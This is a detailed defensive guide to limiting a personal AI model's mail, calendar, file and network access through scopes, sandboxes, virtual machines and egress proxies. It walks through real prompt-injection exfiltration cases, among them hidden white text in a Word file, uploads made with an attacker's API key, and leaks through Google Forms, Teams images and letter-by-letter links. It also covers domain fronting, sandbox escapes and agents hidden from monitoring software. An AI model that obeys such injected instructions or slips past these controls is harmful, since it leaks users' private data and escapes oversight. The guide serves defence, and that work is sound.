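Some agents do need this kind of access, such as one that manages room bookings across a company overnight. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, can limit them to certain mailboxes. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how an administrator sets this up:

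1. Define the group of mailboxes, for example those of one department.
2. Register the application in Exchange.
3. Give the application a role, such as reading mail, for that group only.
4. Remove any organisation-wide version of the same permission from Microsoft Entra.

The fourth step is essential because Exchange and Entra permissions add up. An application allowed to read the sales department's mail under Exchange and everyone's mail under Entra can read everyone's mail. Microsoft's test command ignores Entra permissions, so it can report that a mailbox is out of scope when the application can still read it.

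Permission changes take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach the application, which is too slow to stop an agent that is already misbehaving. The test command bypasses this delay, so it may show a restriction that isn't yet in force.

These controls limit access by mailbox, not by message, and apply only to applications that act without a user. The consultant's assistant works for one person, so it doesn't need application permissions.

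### A separate mailbox

The simplest way to hide most of a mailbox from an agent is to connect the agent to a different mailbox. The consultant can create an address for her assistant, then set a rule in her own mailbox that forwards messages from known suppliers to that address. The assistant's token covers everything in the new mailbox, but that mailbox contains little except invoices.

A rule that forwards mail to the assistant's own mailbox provides limits that scopes lack. It can select messages by sender, and it normally applies only to new mail, so the assistant can't read older messages. If the user also deletes messages from the assistant's mailbox after a week, the assistant can read only the last seven days of forwarded mail.

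A loose forwarding rule removes much of this protection. If it forwards every email with "invoice" in the subject line, anyone can reach the assistant by using that word. Forwarding only emails from a list of suppliers' addresses is better, although attackers can forge a sender's address or break into a supplier's account. The consultant should also never use the assistant's address to register for services or recover accounts, because the assistant would then receive reset links.

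A separate mailbox doesn't help with sorting her main inbox, because the assistant can't see it.

### A calendar with only free and busy times

Google Calendar and Outlook let a user share a calendar with another account so that it shows only when she is free or busy. If the consultant shares hers this way with the assistant's account, the assistant can't see more than that, even if its token has a broader scope, because delegated access never exceeds what the account itself can see.

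Connectors often request too much access. CData, which sells data connectors, acknowledges that Google has read-only calendar scopes but that its own product offers only the full-access scope. Google's general guide to its MCP servers lists a free-and-busy scope for calendars, but also one that reads every event. Narrower access can be enough, as in the scheduling company Cronofy's free-and-busy connection, which uses only two calendar scopes, one for the list of calendars and one for availability.

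Hiding event details also prevents the calendar attack in the Gemini study, because an assistant that receives only blocks of time never reads the event title, where an attacker could hide instructions. But the assistant then can't tell a flexible lunch from a court hearing or allow for travel between meetings.

Google also has a scope for calendars that the application created, so an assistant could write proposed appointments in its own calendar without changing the user's appointments. In a forum post, *Scope issue Calendar API*, a developer reported permission errors when combining this scope with a free-and-busy scope. One post is weak evidence, but the combination needs testing before anyone relies on it. An assistant that can write in its own calendar may still be able to invite guests.

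### A filtering gateway

A filtering gateway is a credential broker that also checks the content of mail and gives the agent only the messages that meet its rules. It can filter messages by sender, label or date, remove hidden text, and refuse to send mail to unknown recipients. With Gmail, it can hold a token that allows sending but give the agent only a tool for saving drafts.

Nylas sells a hosted service of this kind. Its customers can restrict an agent to one account and to certain actions, and Nylas advises them not to rely on instructions in the prompt to enforce those limits. An ordinary Nylas application key covers every account connected to the application, so a business with several users should create a narrower key for each agent. Nylas logs allowed and refused requests from these narrower keys and keeps the logs for 400 days.

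To send a message through Nylas's MCP server, the agent must call a confirmation tool and then a sending tool. This protects the user only if a person or a separate program has to act between the two calls. Otherwise, a hijacked agent can confirm its own message and send it.

An allowlist of safe senders is more reliable than a filter that tries to block dangerous mail. Password-reset messages come in many languages and wordings, so a gateway that searches for typical phrases will miss some. A hosted gateway also gives another company access to the mailbox, which may breach the consultant's confidentiality agreements with her clients.

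### A draft queue

With a draft queue, the agent writes messages and the user sends them. Microsoft's permissions can enforce this, but Gmail users need a gateway. In either case, the agent must not be able to create calendar events with guests, because it could send the text in an invitation without approval.

Before she sends a draft, the consultant should check every recipient, including anyone copied, and any links, attachments or account numbers. This works well for a few messages a day, but people check less carefully the more messages they have to approve.

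A draft can also leak data before anyone sends it. If it contains an image from the web, the user's mail program may load the image when she opens the draft, as the employee's program did in EchoLeak. Plain-text drafts avoid this.

### Scopes for the consultant's assistant

The consultant should start by giving the assistant a separate mailbox and letting it see only free and busy times on her calendar. This is enough access for it to save invoices and propose meetings. When a client asks to meet, she can forward the message to the assistant, which suggests times and wording in its own window. She pastes the text into her reply, so the assistant never needs permission to send email.

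| Job | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Saving invoices | `gmail.readonly` for the assistant's mailbox | `Mail.Read` for the assistant's mailbox |
| Proposing meeting times | `calendar.freebusy`, with her calendar shared as free and busy only | `Calendars.Read.Shared`, with her calendar shared as free and busy only |
| Sorting her main inbox, if she adds it later | A gateway that holds `gmail.modify` and offers only reading and labelling | `Mail.ReadWrite` without `Mail.Send` |

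Sorting her mail should come last because it gives the agent access to her whole mailbox, including password-reset links. Before she allows it, she should switch her important accounts to a different recovery address. None of the three jobs needs permission to change mail settings or write to her calendar.

A user can register her own copy of the assistant with Google through the set-up for personal use. This registration works for only one account and doesn't require Google to review the application.

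Once everything is connected, she should compare the permissions shown in each account's list of connected applications with the table. She should also ask the assistant to send her a test message. The test succeeds only if the assistant tries to send the message and the provider refuses. If the model declines to try, the test doesn't show whether the token allows sending.

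## How the running agent is separated from the computer

Limits on folders and mail work only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces them. If an agent program checks file paths but also lets the model run shell commands, a command may open a file that the path check would have blocked. Isolation moves enforcement into something the agent's processes can't change, such as the kernel or a hypervisor.

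The methods differ mainly in how much the agent shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The table lists them from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Method | Still shared with the host | What an escape would take | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account or session | The kernel, installed programs, the network, files open to every account | A bug that gives one account another's rights, or a carelessly shared file | Almost no loss of speed, but folders need setting up |
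| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel and whatever the rules allow | A kernel bug, a gap in the rules, or a more powerful program that accepts the agent's requests | Little loss of speed, but some tools stop working |
| Container | The kernel and any shared folders | A kernel bug or a careless setting | A short start-up, and a set of software to maintain |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface, and any shared folders | Usually a bug in gVisor and then another in the host's defences | Slower file and network operations, and some incompatible programs |
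| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and any shared folders | A bug in the hypervisor or its simulated devices | Memory and disk space for a second operating system, and a slower start |
| Separate computer | Often the local network and online accounts | An attack over the network, or a reused password | A second machine to pay for and update |

This order applies when the methods are set up with equal care. For example, a virtual machine that shares the consultant's whole home folder protects her files less than a sandbox that allows access to only one folder. None of the methods limits what the agent's tokens permit.

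### Methods that share the host's kernel

A separate account keeps the agent out of the user's private files, but two accounts can still share a desktop. A program on a shared desktop may be able to read the clipboard, imitate another program's window or send keystrokes to that program. A separate session reduces these risks by giving the agent its own desktop, clipboard and input devices, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

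An operating-system sandbox keeps the agent under the user's account but denies it some of that account's rights. On macOS, the kernel does this through a built-in system called Seatbelt, which checks a process's requests against a list of rules. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts a program with a private view of the disk, in which only selected folders exist. Linux also has Landlock, which lets a program permanently give up access to files for itself and every process it later starts.

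*Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's first account of Claude Code's sandbox, explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent could send out any keys it can read if its network access isn't limited, and without file limits it could change files that other programs rely on and so gain network access.

A sandbox can also fail without a kernel bug if it lets the agent contact a more powerful program. Docker, the most common software for running containers, can usually open any file on the computer where it runs. Anthropic therefore warns that giving a sandboxed agent access to Docker's control socket effectively gives it access to the host computer.

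A container gives the agent a private view of the computer, as bubblewrap does, but it also has its own software and usually has limits on memory and processor time. The owner can delete it and start again from a clean copy. On Windows and macOS, Docker normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. An agent that escaped from its container would still be inside that virtual machine. It could access the other containers and any folders the virtual machine can open, but it would have to escape from the virtual machine as well to control the laptop.

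One isolation layer can interfere with another. Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs privileges that Docker containers often lack. The sandbox has a mode that works without them, but Anthropic says this mode considerably weakens security and advises using it only if something else provides the isolation.

### Methods with a kernel of their own

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another layer between a container and the host's kernel. When a program in the container asks to open a file or start a process, gVisor handles the request itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. Many kernel bugs are then out of the program's reach. The extra step slows down programs that open thousands of small files but hardly affects long calculations. gVisor runs only on Linux, so a Mac or Windows user would need a virtual machine first.

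Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to isolate the code that Claude runs in its chat service, claude.ai. Each session gets a temporary file system, and the code can't access the user's computer. This limits the possible damage, but it also means the agent can't work in the user's folders.

In a virtual machine, an agent that gains administrator rights controls only the guest, the simulated computer. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a simulated device such as the network card, unless the owner has opened an easier route through a shared folder or clipboard. Capable models have sometimes left their sandboxes, and Microsoft cites research on this ability as a reason it plans to add micro-VMs to Windows. These stripped-down virtual machines use less memory than full ones but still rely on a hypervisor for separation.

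A separate computer shares no kernel or hypervisor with the laptop, but it may still be on the same home network. If the consultant signs in to her usual cloud storage on the separate computer, the service may copy the files she wanted to protect onto it. Businesses can rent a separate computer through a service such as Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a cloud PC that administrators can discard after a compromise.

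Anthropic reports that the established isolation components in its products have held up. These include hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, a Linux filter that limits which requests a process can make to the kernel. The failures came from software that Anthropic wrote around these components. This is one company's account of its own incidents, but it is a good reason to prefer widely used isolation software to an agent developer's own.

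### Claude Code keeps its controller outside the sandbox

Claude Code's controlling process runs under the user's account and determines how to carry out each tool call. When the sandbox is on and the model requests a shell command, this process starts the command inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The sandbox's limits also apply to every process the command starts, so a script can't avoid them by launching another program.

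Anthropic chose this design because a coding agent needs the developer's files, installed tools and network. It also expected most users to understand the commands they were asked to approve. The sandbox starts quickly, needs no container and reduces the number of approval requests.

The disadvantage is that much of the agent runs outside the sandbox. This includes the built-in file tools, as well as local MCP servers unless the user starts them through Anthropic's separate sandboxing tool. If Claude controls applications by clicking and typing, it does so on the user's real desktop.

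The controlling process can also make exceptions. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. That request goes through the normal permission process, but a person may not see it, because in auto mode a classifier handles command approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval could let a command run outside the sandbox.

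If the sandbox can't start at all, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. Users can change both behaviours:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting makes a missing sandbox an error. The third prevents Claude from asking for an exception, although commands on the user's exclusion list still run outside the sandbox.

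Three flaws reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 show another risk of running the controller outside the sandbox. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. A sandbox around the model's commands would not have contained the attacker's command, because the model hadn't requested it. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

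### Why Claude Cowork moved parts of the agent to the host

Anthropic built Cowork for office workers and didn't think they should have to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that was always on. The first version ran the whole agent, including the agent loop that exchanges messages with the model and starts tool calls, in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to let a command run outside it.

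Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two work outside the guest's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control of the guest. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them simple.

Anthropic later moved two components to the host:

| Component | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork at first | Cowork after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
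| Agent loop | Host | Virtual machine | Host |
| Shell commands and code written by the model | Sandbox on the host | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| Local MCP servers | Host | Virtual machine | Host |

Anthropic moved the agent loop from the virtual machine to the host because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. If such a failure occurs now, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections available to code the agent runs.

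That is a good argument about the model's code, but the loop itself lost some protection. It processes text from strangers' documents, and an attacker who exploited a bug in that processing would now be running code on the host instead of in the guest, as in the first version.

Anthropic had different reasons for moving local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some also needed to work with programs on the host, such as a database, which they couldn't do from inside the virtual machine.

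This second move probably removed more protection. A local MCP server now has whatever access the user's account gives it, and a hijacked model can call any tool the server offers. If the consultant installed a server that searches her disk, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make the model use it to look for contracts outside the folder she selected. Anthropic leaves the choice of servers to administrators, but the consultant has none, so she would have to assess each server herself. The move didn't affect remote MCP servers, because they never ran on the user's computer.

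### The Windows agent workspace and its successor

Copilot Actions runs in the Windows agent workspace, a separate session that shares the Windows kernel with the user's session. Escaping the workspace would therefore require a flaw in Windows but not in a hypervisor. Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of Windows.

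Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft keeps local MCP servers from its official registry inside the workspace by default. Preview versions of Windows have done this since December 2025, and Windows prompts the user before an agent runs one of these servers. The agent can also use any application installed for all users of the computer, unless the owner reinstalls it for particular accounts. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and it is then enabled for everyone who uses the computer.

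Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced in November that members of the Windows Insider testing programme would start to receive Copilot Actions in the workspace. The workspace was still an experimental preview and off by default in December, when the change notes on its support page end. In early versions, the computer wouldn't sleep while Copilot had an active conversation.

Microsoft has since released a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Agent developers use it to list the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces the list. The June 2026 preview offered two kinds of isolation. Process isolation restricts particular processes, much like Claude Code's sandbox, and GitHub Copilot CLI uses it for code the agent generates. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and session, but the first release supported only sessions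 without a visible desktop, so it couldn't replace the workspace for an agent that clicks through applications.

MXC became generally available in October. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes a coding agent that may read a server's configuration but not change it. Even if the model decides that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, Windows should block the change. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that companies couldn't yet manage these limits centrally through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

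With MXC, developers can put the whole agent or only some of its tools in a container, and these two options protect against different things. A user therefore can't tell how well an agent is isolated just from knowing that it uses MXC.

### Advice on running OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft advised organisations to run OpenClaw only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer that nobody uses for daily work. It said the agent should have its own accounts with limited rights, and the machine should hold no sensitive data. Microsoft gave this advice because OpenClaw reads untrusted text and can download and run add-ons while holding long-lived credentials. It said that most organisations might be right not to use OpenClaw at all.

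Owners are advised to reinstall the agent regularly and to rebuild the machine at once after any strange behavior, on the assumption that isolation will sometimes fail to prevent a compromise. Backing up OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's work without its credentials, while backing up the whole configuration folder makes restoring easier but includes the tokens. Either backup could also contain instructions that an attacker planted, so the owner should restore one made before the trouble began.

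Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave similar advice in May. Its *Case Study* (2026) draws on the experience of government agencies and companies that tried OpenClaw, including Grab, Tencent and Microsoft. It recommends running the agent on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, and using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It also advises owners to test the limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden.

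IMDA warns that basic Docker or virtual-machine set-ups may not isolate OpenClaw sufficiently, because containers share the host's kernel. Virtual machines have their own kernels, so that reason applies only to containers. But the warning applies to both, because an isolated agent can still do harm if it has open network access and a powerful token.

By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and more than ten critical. Popular software attracts more people looking for flaws, and OpenClaw's developers had fixed many of these. Still, the number is a strong reason not to rely only on OpenClaw's own checks.

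OpenClaw's defaults have become somewhat stricter. Before Microsoft's advice, OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) release locked down direct messages from strangers. Days after the advice, OpenClaw (2026) blocked a Docker setting that let a sandbox join another container's network. Neither change turned the sandbox on for everyone, and in May IMDA still described an agent that, unless the user enabled sandboxing, could open any file the user could, including OpenClaw's own stored tokens.

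Turning on isolation didn't always give the expected protection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026) records that OpenClaw's container for web browsing started Chromium with the browser's own sandbox switched off. A malicious page that exploited a browser bug would have had one less barrier to get through.

Windows users have had another option since June, when Microsoft announced that OpenClaw could run with MXC and that a companion application would help set it up. This is easier than maintaining a virtual machine, but it doesn't follow Microsoft's February advice if the agent still runs on the computer the owner uses every day.

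Isolating an agent from the computer also doesn't separate the people who share it. The United Nations University notes in *From Laptop to Organization* that OpenClaw was designed for one user. By default, it combines all conversations into one context, so on a shared installation one person could see another's files and keys. A business would need a separate instance for each person, even if it ran the agent in a virtual machine.

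### Whether a fully isolated assistant is still useful

People install a personal assistant to work with their mail, appointments and files. If a virtual machine contains none of these, the agent is safe but has little to do. For example, the isolated code in Anthropic's chat service can't work in a folder on the user's laptop. IMDA accepts that users have to trade some safety for usefulness.

The usual reply is that an isolated agent can still have some access. The owner starts with an empty environment and adds what a job needs, such as one folder or a separate mailbox. Microsoft makes the same argument in its October announcement, rejecting a choice between giving agents unrestricted access and banning them.

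This works well for jobs whose needs are easy to list. Saving invoices requires one folder and one mailbox, so the consultant would lose almost nothing by moving that job to a virtual machine. It works less well for someone who wants to ask an assistant about anything in ten years of files and messages. That person could copy the files into the virtual machine, which would protect the originals from damage, but a hijacked agent could still leak the copies. The objection is largely correct for an assistant like that, because isolation can protect the rest of the computer but not the information the agent needs to answer.

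### How isolation hides the agent from security software

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers. It records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, then looks for suspicious patterns. It gets much of this information from the computer's own kernel.

A virtual machine has a different kernel from the host, so if an agent in the guest starts a shell, searches a folder and runs a downloaded program, the EDR software on the host detects only the activity of the hypervisor's process. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and the answer was that the boundary containing Claude also kept their software out.

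The same problem affects searches for unapproved agents. Microsoft published queries that find OpenClaw by searching records of running programs for its names. A copy in a virtual machine won't appear in the laptop's records under those names unless the virtual machine has its own monitoring software.

Cowork lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. This helps an investigation, but Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't live monitoring. Installing monitoring software in the guest restores much of the detail, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to turn the software off. The guest should therefore send its records elsewhere as it creates them. IMDA recommends keeping logging under the control of a system the agent can't change. It also notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder, which the computer clears when it restarts.

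Weaker isolation can let administrators see more of what an agent does. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session and whose tool calls can run in containers. Windows can tag the agent's processes, and Microsoft's security products can report on them to administrators. A company with staff who watch those reports may reasonably prefer this for low-risk work. A stronger barrier is much more useful than visibility to someone who has nobody watching the reports because they work alone.

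### Isolation for the consultant's assistant

The separate account is the minimum for the consultant's laptop. If she uses a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, she should put it in a virtual machine or on a spare computer that she has wiped. Her assistant does little heavy computing, so the main drawbacks are some memory use and the time needed to keep a second operating system up to date.

She should run the virtual machine from the assistant's account instead of her own. The hypervisor's process normally has the rights of the account that started it, so if the agent escaped the virtual machine, it would still have to get past the laptop's file permissions. She should share only the folder for new invoices with the virtual machine and turn off the shared clipboard. Temporary files can stay inside the virtual machine.

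If she prefers Cowork, it includes the virtual machine. She should then avoid local MCP servers, because they would run outside the virtual machine, under the account she uses for Cowork.

Before connecting any accounts, she should save a snapshot of the clean virtual machine. If the assistant later behaves strangely, she can revoke its tokens, restore the snapshot, install the latest updates and reconnect the accounts. She should also keep copies of the assistant's logs outside the virtual machine, because restoring the snapshot would erase the ones inside.

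## How outbound connections are limited

A virtual machine can hide most of the laptop from an agent, but an agent with an open network connection can still send whatever it reads to anyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects reports of such leaks, argues that data theft by prompt injection requires private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft, and he thinks the third is usually the easiest to remove. The consultant's assistant needs the first two because its job is to read outsiders' documents alongside her own.

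### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An agent that can edit a shell start-up file can bypass network limits by adding commands that later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users turn off the sandbox's file limits and keep its network limits, but Anthropic advises users to do this only for work in which they trust the agent not to extend its own access.

The consultant's assistant has to read the invoices, so file limits can't protect them. Only a network limit can stop the assistant from sending them elsewhere.

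An exception meant to loosen file limits can also remove network limits. If a user excludes a command from Claude Code's sandbox because it needs one more folder, that command gets unrestricted network access. Adding the folder to the allowed list instead keeps the network limits in place.

### The path through an egress proxy

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the processes inside it. Suppose a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to open a page over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic:

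1. The command has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection. On macOS, the kernel by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. The command finds the proxy's address in an environment variable, connects to it and names the host it wants, such as `example.com`.
3. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the settings determine whether the user decides, a classifier decides or the proxy refuses.
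4. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own computer or certain other local addresses, so an allowed name can't become a route to a private service on the laptop.
5. The proxy connects and passes data in both directions. The command and the website set up the encryption between themselves, so the proxy can't read what it passes on.

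The proxy can therefore record the host, the port, the time and the amount of data, but not which page the command requested, whose account it used, or whether it was downloading or uploading an invoice.

A command can hide its real destination from the proxy through a technique called domain fronting. It names an allowed site to the proxy, then names a different site inside the encrypted request. This can work when both sites use the same delivery network, as many websites do. Some networks reject such mismatches, but Anthropic lists the technique as a possible way around its proxy.

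To read the contents of a connection, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate in place of the website's, reads the request, encrypts it again and sends it on. Programs in the sandbox must first be set up to trust that certificate, and the proxy then handles every password and message in readable form. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI has a proxy that can allow a connection, block it and record the attempt, or decrypt it. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting turns on decryption, but only to replace placeholder credentials with real ones, not to filter content.

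A proxy also can't limit traffic that doesn't go through it. Many set-ups only give programs the proxy's address, and a program can ignore it and connect directly. Anthropic's instructions for company networks describe a proxy setting as "routing, not enforcement." Claude Code's sandbox forces traffic through its proxy only for shell commands, so its list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool or local MCP servers.

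Enforcement can also fail because of a bug. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that the software behind this sandbox once failed to enforce its network limit when the user had listed no allowed domains. An empty list meant to block all connections could therefore have allowed them. Anthropic has fixed the bug, but it is a good reason to test a block before relying on it.

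### The credentials test of February 2026

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This shows why an outbound limit shouldn't depend on what the user seems to want. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often employees would fall for the email.

Anthropic's defences in the model rely on comparing the agent's actions with the user's intent. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to upload keys, the upload stands out because the user didn't ask for it. Here, the employee had pasted in the instruction themselves, so the action matched the request. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Detecting the attack by checking intent would have required knowing that the employee didn't understand what they had pasted.

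An egress control refuses connections to unlisted addresses, no matter who requests them. A filter that searched outgoing data for keys would have been less reliable, because Claude encoded the keys first, as the prompt instructed.

The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When staff posted it in the company's Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

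### How files left Cowork through Anthropic's own address

Blocking unlisted addresses would have stopped that prompt, but an attacker can use a listed one. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude's code tool could connect only to a short list of domains, mostly for installing software. The first was `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to access Anthropic's services, including file storage.

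In Rehberger's attack, a document contained instructions for Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key. An API key is a secret that identifies the account making a request, so the file went to the attacker's account. Claude often refused at first because a key in a document looked suspicious. Rehberger got around this by mixing in harmless code, such as a line that printed "Hello, world".

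Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, it told him that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope. He had already suggested fixing the problem by letting the tool communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The weakness was still there when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a similar attack on a folder of property documents. The user gave Cowork a Word file that appeared to contain instructions for analysing the documents, but it also had hidden instructions in tiny white text. Cowork followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval at any point. The demonstration used Haiku, a smaller model,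 but the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in a separate test.

The virtual machine and the proxy both worked as designed. The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts requests to Anthropic's address. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

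Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program. The request's origin is visible only inside the virtual machine. But because the proxy runs there too, an agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

### An allowed domain allows everything on it

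After the disclosure, Anthropic stopped thinking of an allowlist as a filter on destinations and began to describe it as a "capability grant". Anyone who allows a domain allows every function that a program can reach through it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives examples from domains that people often add:

| Allowed domain | Usual reason | Another use |
|---|---|---|
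| `registry.npmjs.org` | Installing JavaScript packages | Publishing stolen data as a package |
| `github.com` | Downloading code | Uploading files to a public repository |
| `docs.google.com` | Reading shared documents | Submitting data to an attacker's Google Form |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Reaching one company's storage | Uploading files to an attacker's storage |

The asterisk in the last row matches any name that ends in `.amazonaws.com`. Any Amazon cloud customer can get such a name, so an exact address is much safer.

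Ready-made lists can be broad too. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the cloud version of Codex has no internet access by default while the agent works. Users who turn it on can choose a list of common software sources, which includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. A worse entry is `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address that records the requests it receives. According to Willison, it was on the default list for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025.

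A domain on the allowed list can also become dangerous after someone adds it. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, let its AI agent's answers load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and used it to collect customer data from the agent. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on links.

### Mail, shared documents and calendars

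The main services an assistant uses are hard to restrict by domain because they exist to share information. The address `graph.microsoft.com` gives programs access to mail, calendars, stored files and Teams messages, and Google's Calendar and Drive interfaces share `www.googleapis.com`. Allowing either address for a calendar lookup therefore also allows connections to file storage.

The same addresses also serve attackers' accounts. If the consultant's assistant can run commands, a hijacked model could connect to her mail provider with an attacker's token and save her invoices as drafts in the attacker's mailbox. Her account would show no sent message, and narrow scopes on her token wouldn't prevent this, because the request wouldn't use her token. The assistant could also use her token to send the data by email, if the token's scopes allowed it, or in a calendar invitation.

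In January 2026, Willison reported a leak in Superhuman, a mail program with an AI assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a malicious message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to a Google Form. Superhuman had allowed images from `docs.google.com`, and a form there can store data included in the web address that a program requests. Trying to load an "image" from the form's address submitted the emails. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

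PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes another attack, in which the request that leaked the data came from the user's Teams program rather than from the agent. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, asked for approval before messaging other people but not before messaging its own user. Malicious instructions in a file made the agent send its user a Teams message containing images whose web addresses included download links for her files. Anyone with those links could open the files. When she opened the message, Teams tried to load the images and, in doing so, sent the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials.

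A filter on the agent's connections would not have stopped this leak, because the agent only sent the user a message through an approved Microsoft service. Preventing this kind of leak requires limiting what the agent may put in a message, for example by banning external images, or limiting what the user's programs load automatically.

### Filtering by destination, account, operation and content

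| The filter checks | What it can stop | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Connections to an attacker's own website | Misuse of an allowed service | Keeping the list short and current |
| Account | Uploads with an attacker's key or token | Sending or sharing from the user's account | Decryption, and separate rules for each service |
| Operation | Uploads, messages and changes the job doesn't need | Data hidden in a permitted request | Decryption, and rules that break when a service changes |
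| Content | Recognisable passwords and account numbers | Encoded, reworded or divided data | Decryption, false alarms and access to private text |

Filtering by destination is the easiest method and should come first because it blocks most of the internet. Filtering by account closes the gap that the Cowork attack used. Anthropic warns companies that run Claude Desktop with their own model provider that the agent's shell can use a shared host "with any account's credentials", so a domain list alone doesn't keep data inside the company.

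Some services filter by both account and operation. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, it uses git through a proxy that checks a limited credential and confirms, for example, that the agent is saving changes only to the approved branch (one line of work in a code repository). Like a credential broker, the proxy then adds the real token. Anthropic built this proxy for one program and one kind of task, and a mail assistant would need similar rules for each service it uses.

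Rules based only on a request's HTTP method can block legitimate work and still let data out. Codex can limit an agent to GET and two similar methods, which normally retrieve information, and block POST, which normally submits it. But Superhuman's emails leaked through a GET request. Google and Microsoft both use POST to look up free and busy times, so the rule would also break the consultant's scheduling job. Rules that name the exact function work better. Docker's *Local policy* describes a proxy whose rules can match a request's method, path and query, so a user can allow one part of a service.

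Filtering outbound connections by their content is the hardest way to limit them. Claude's web-fetching tool would not open addresses that the model had made up, so an attacker couldn't simply have Claude add private data to a link. However, the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site contained instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Each step revealed only one more letter, which a filter looking for personal data would probably have missed. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

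Content filters also can't distinguish between a client's address being sent to the client and being sent to a thief, unless other software tracks where the data came from and where it may go. They are useful for flagging obvious secrets, but they are a poor main defence.

### An outbound policy for the consultant's assistant

The consultant's assistant needs very few connections. If it runs in a virtual machine with its own mailbox, the policy could be:

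| Destination | Account | What the proxy permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Hers, with a key that the proxy attaches | Requests for the model's replies, but no file storage |
| Mail provider | The assistant's mailbox | Reading messages and downloading attachments |
| Calendar provider | The assistant's account | Looking up free and busy times |
| Software update sources | None | Downloads, only while she is updating the virtual machine |
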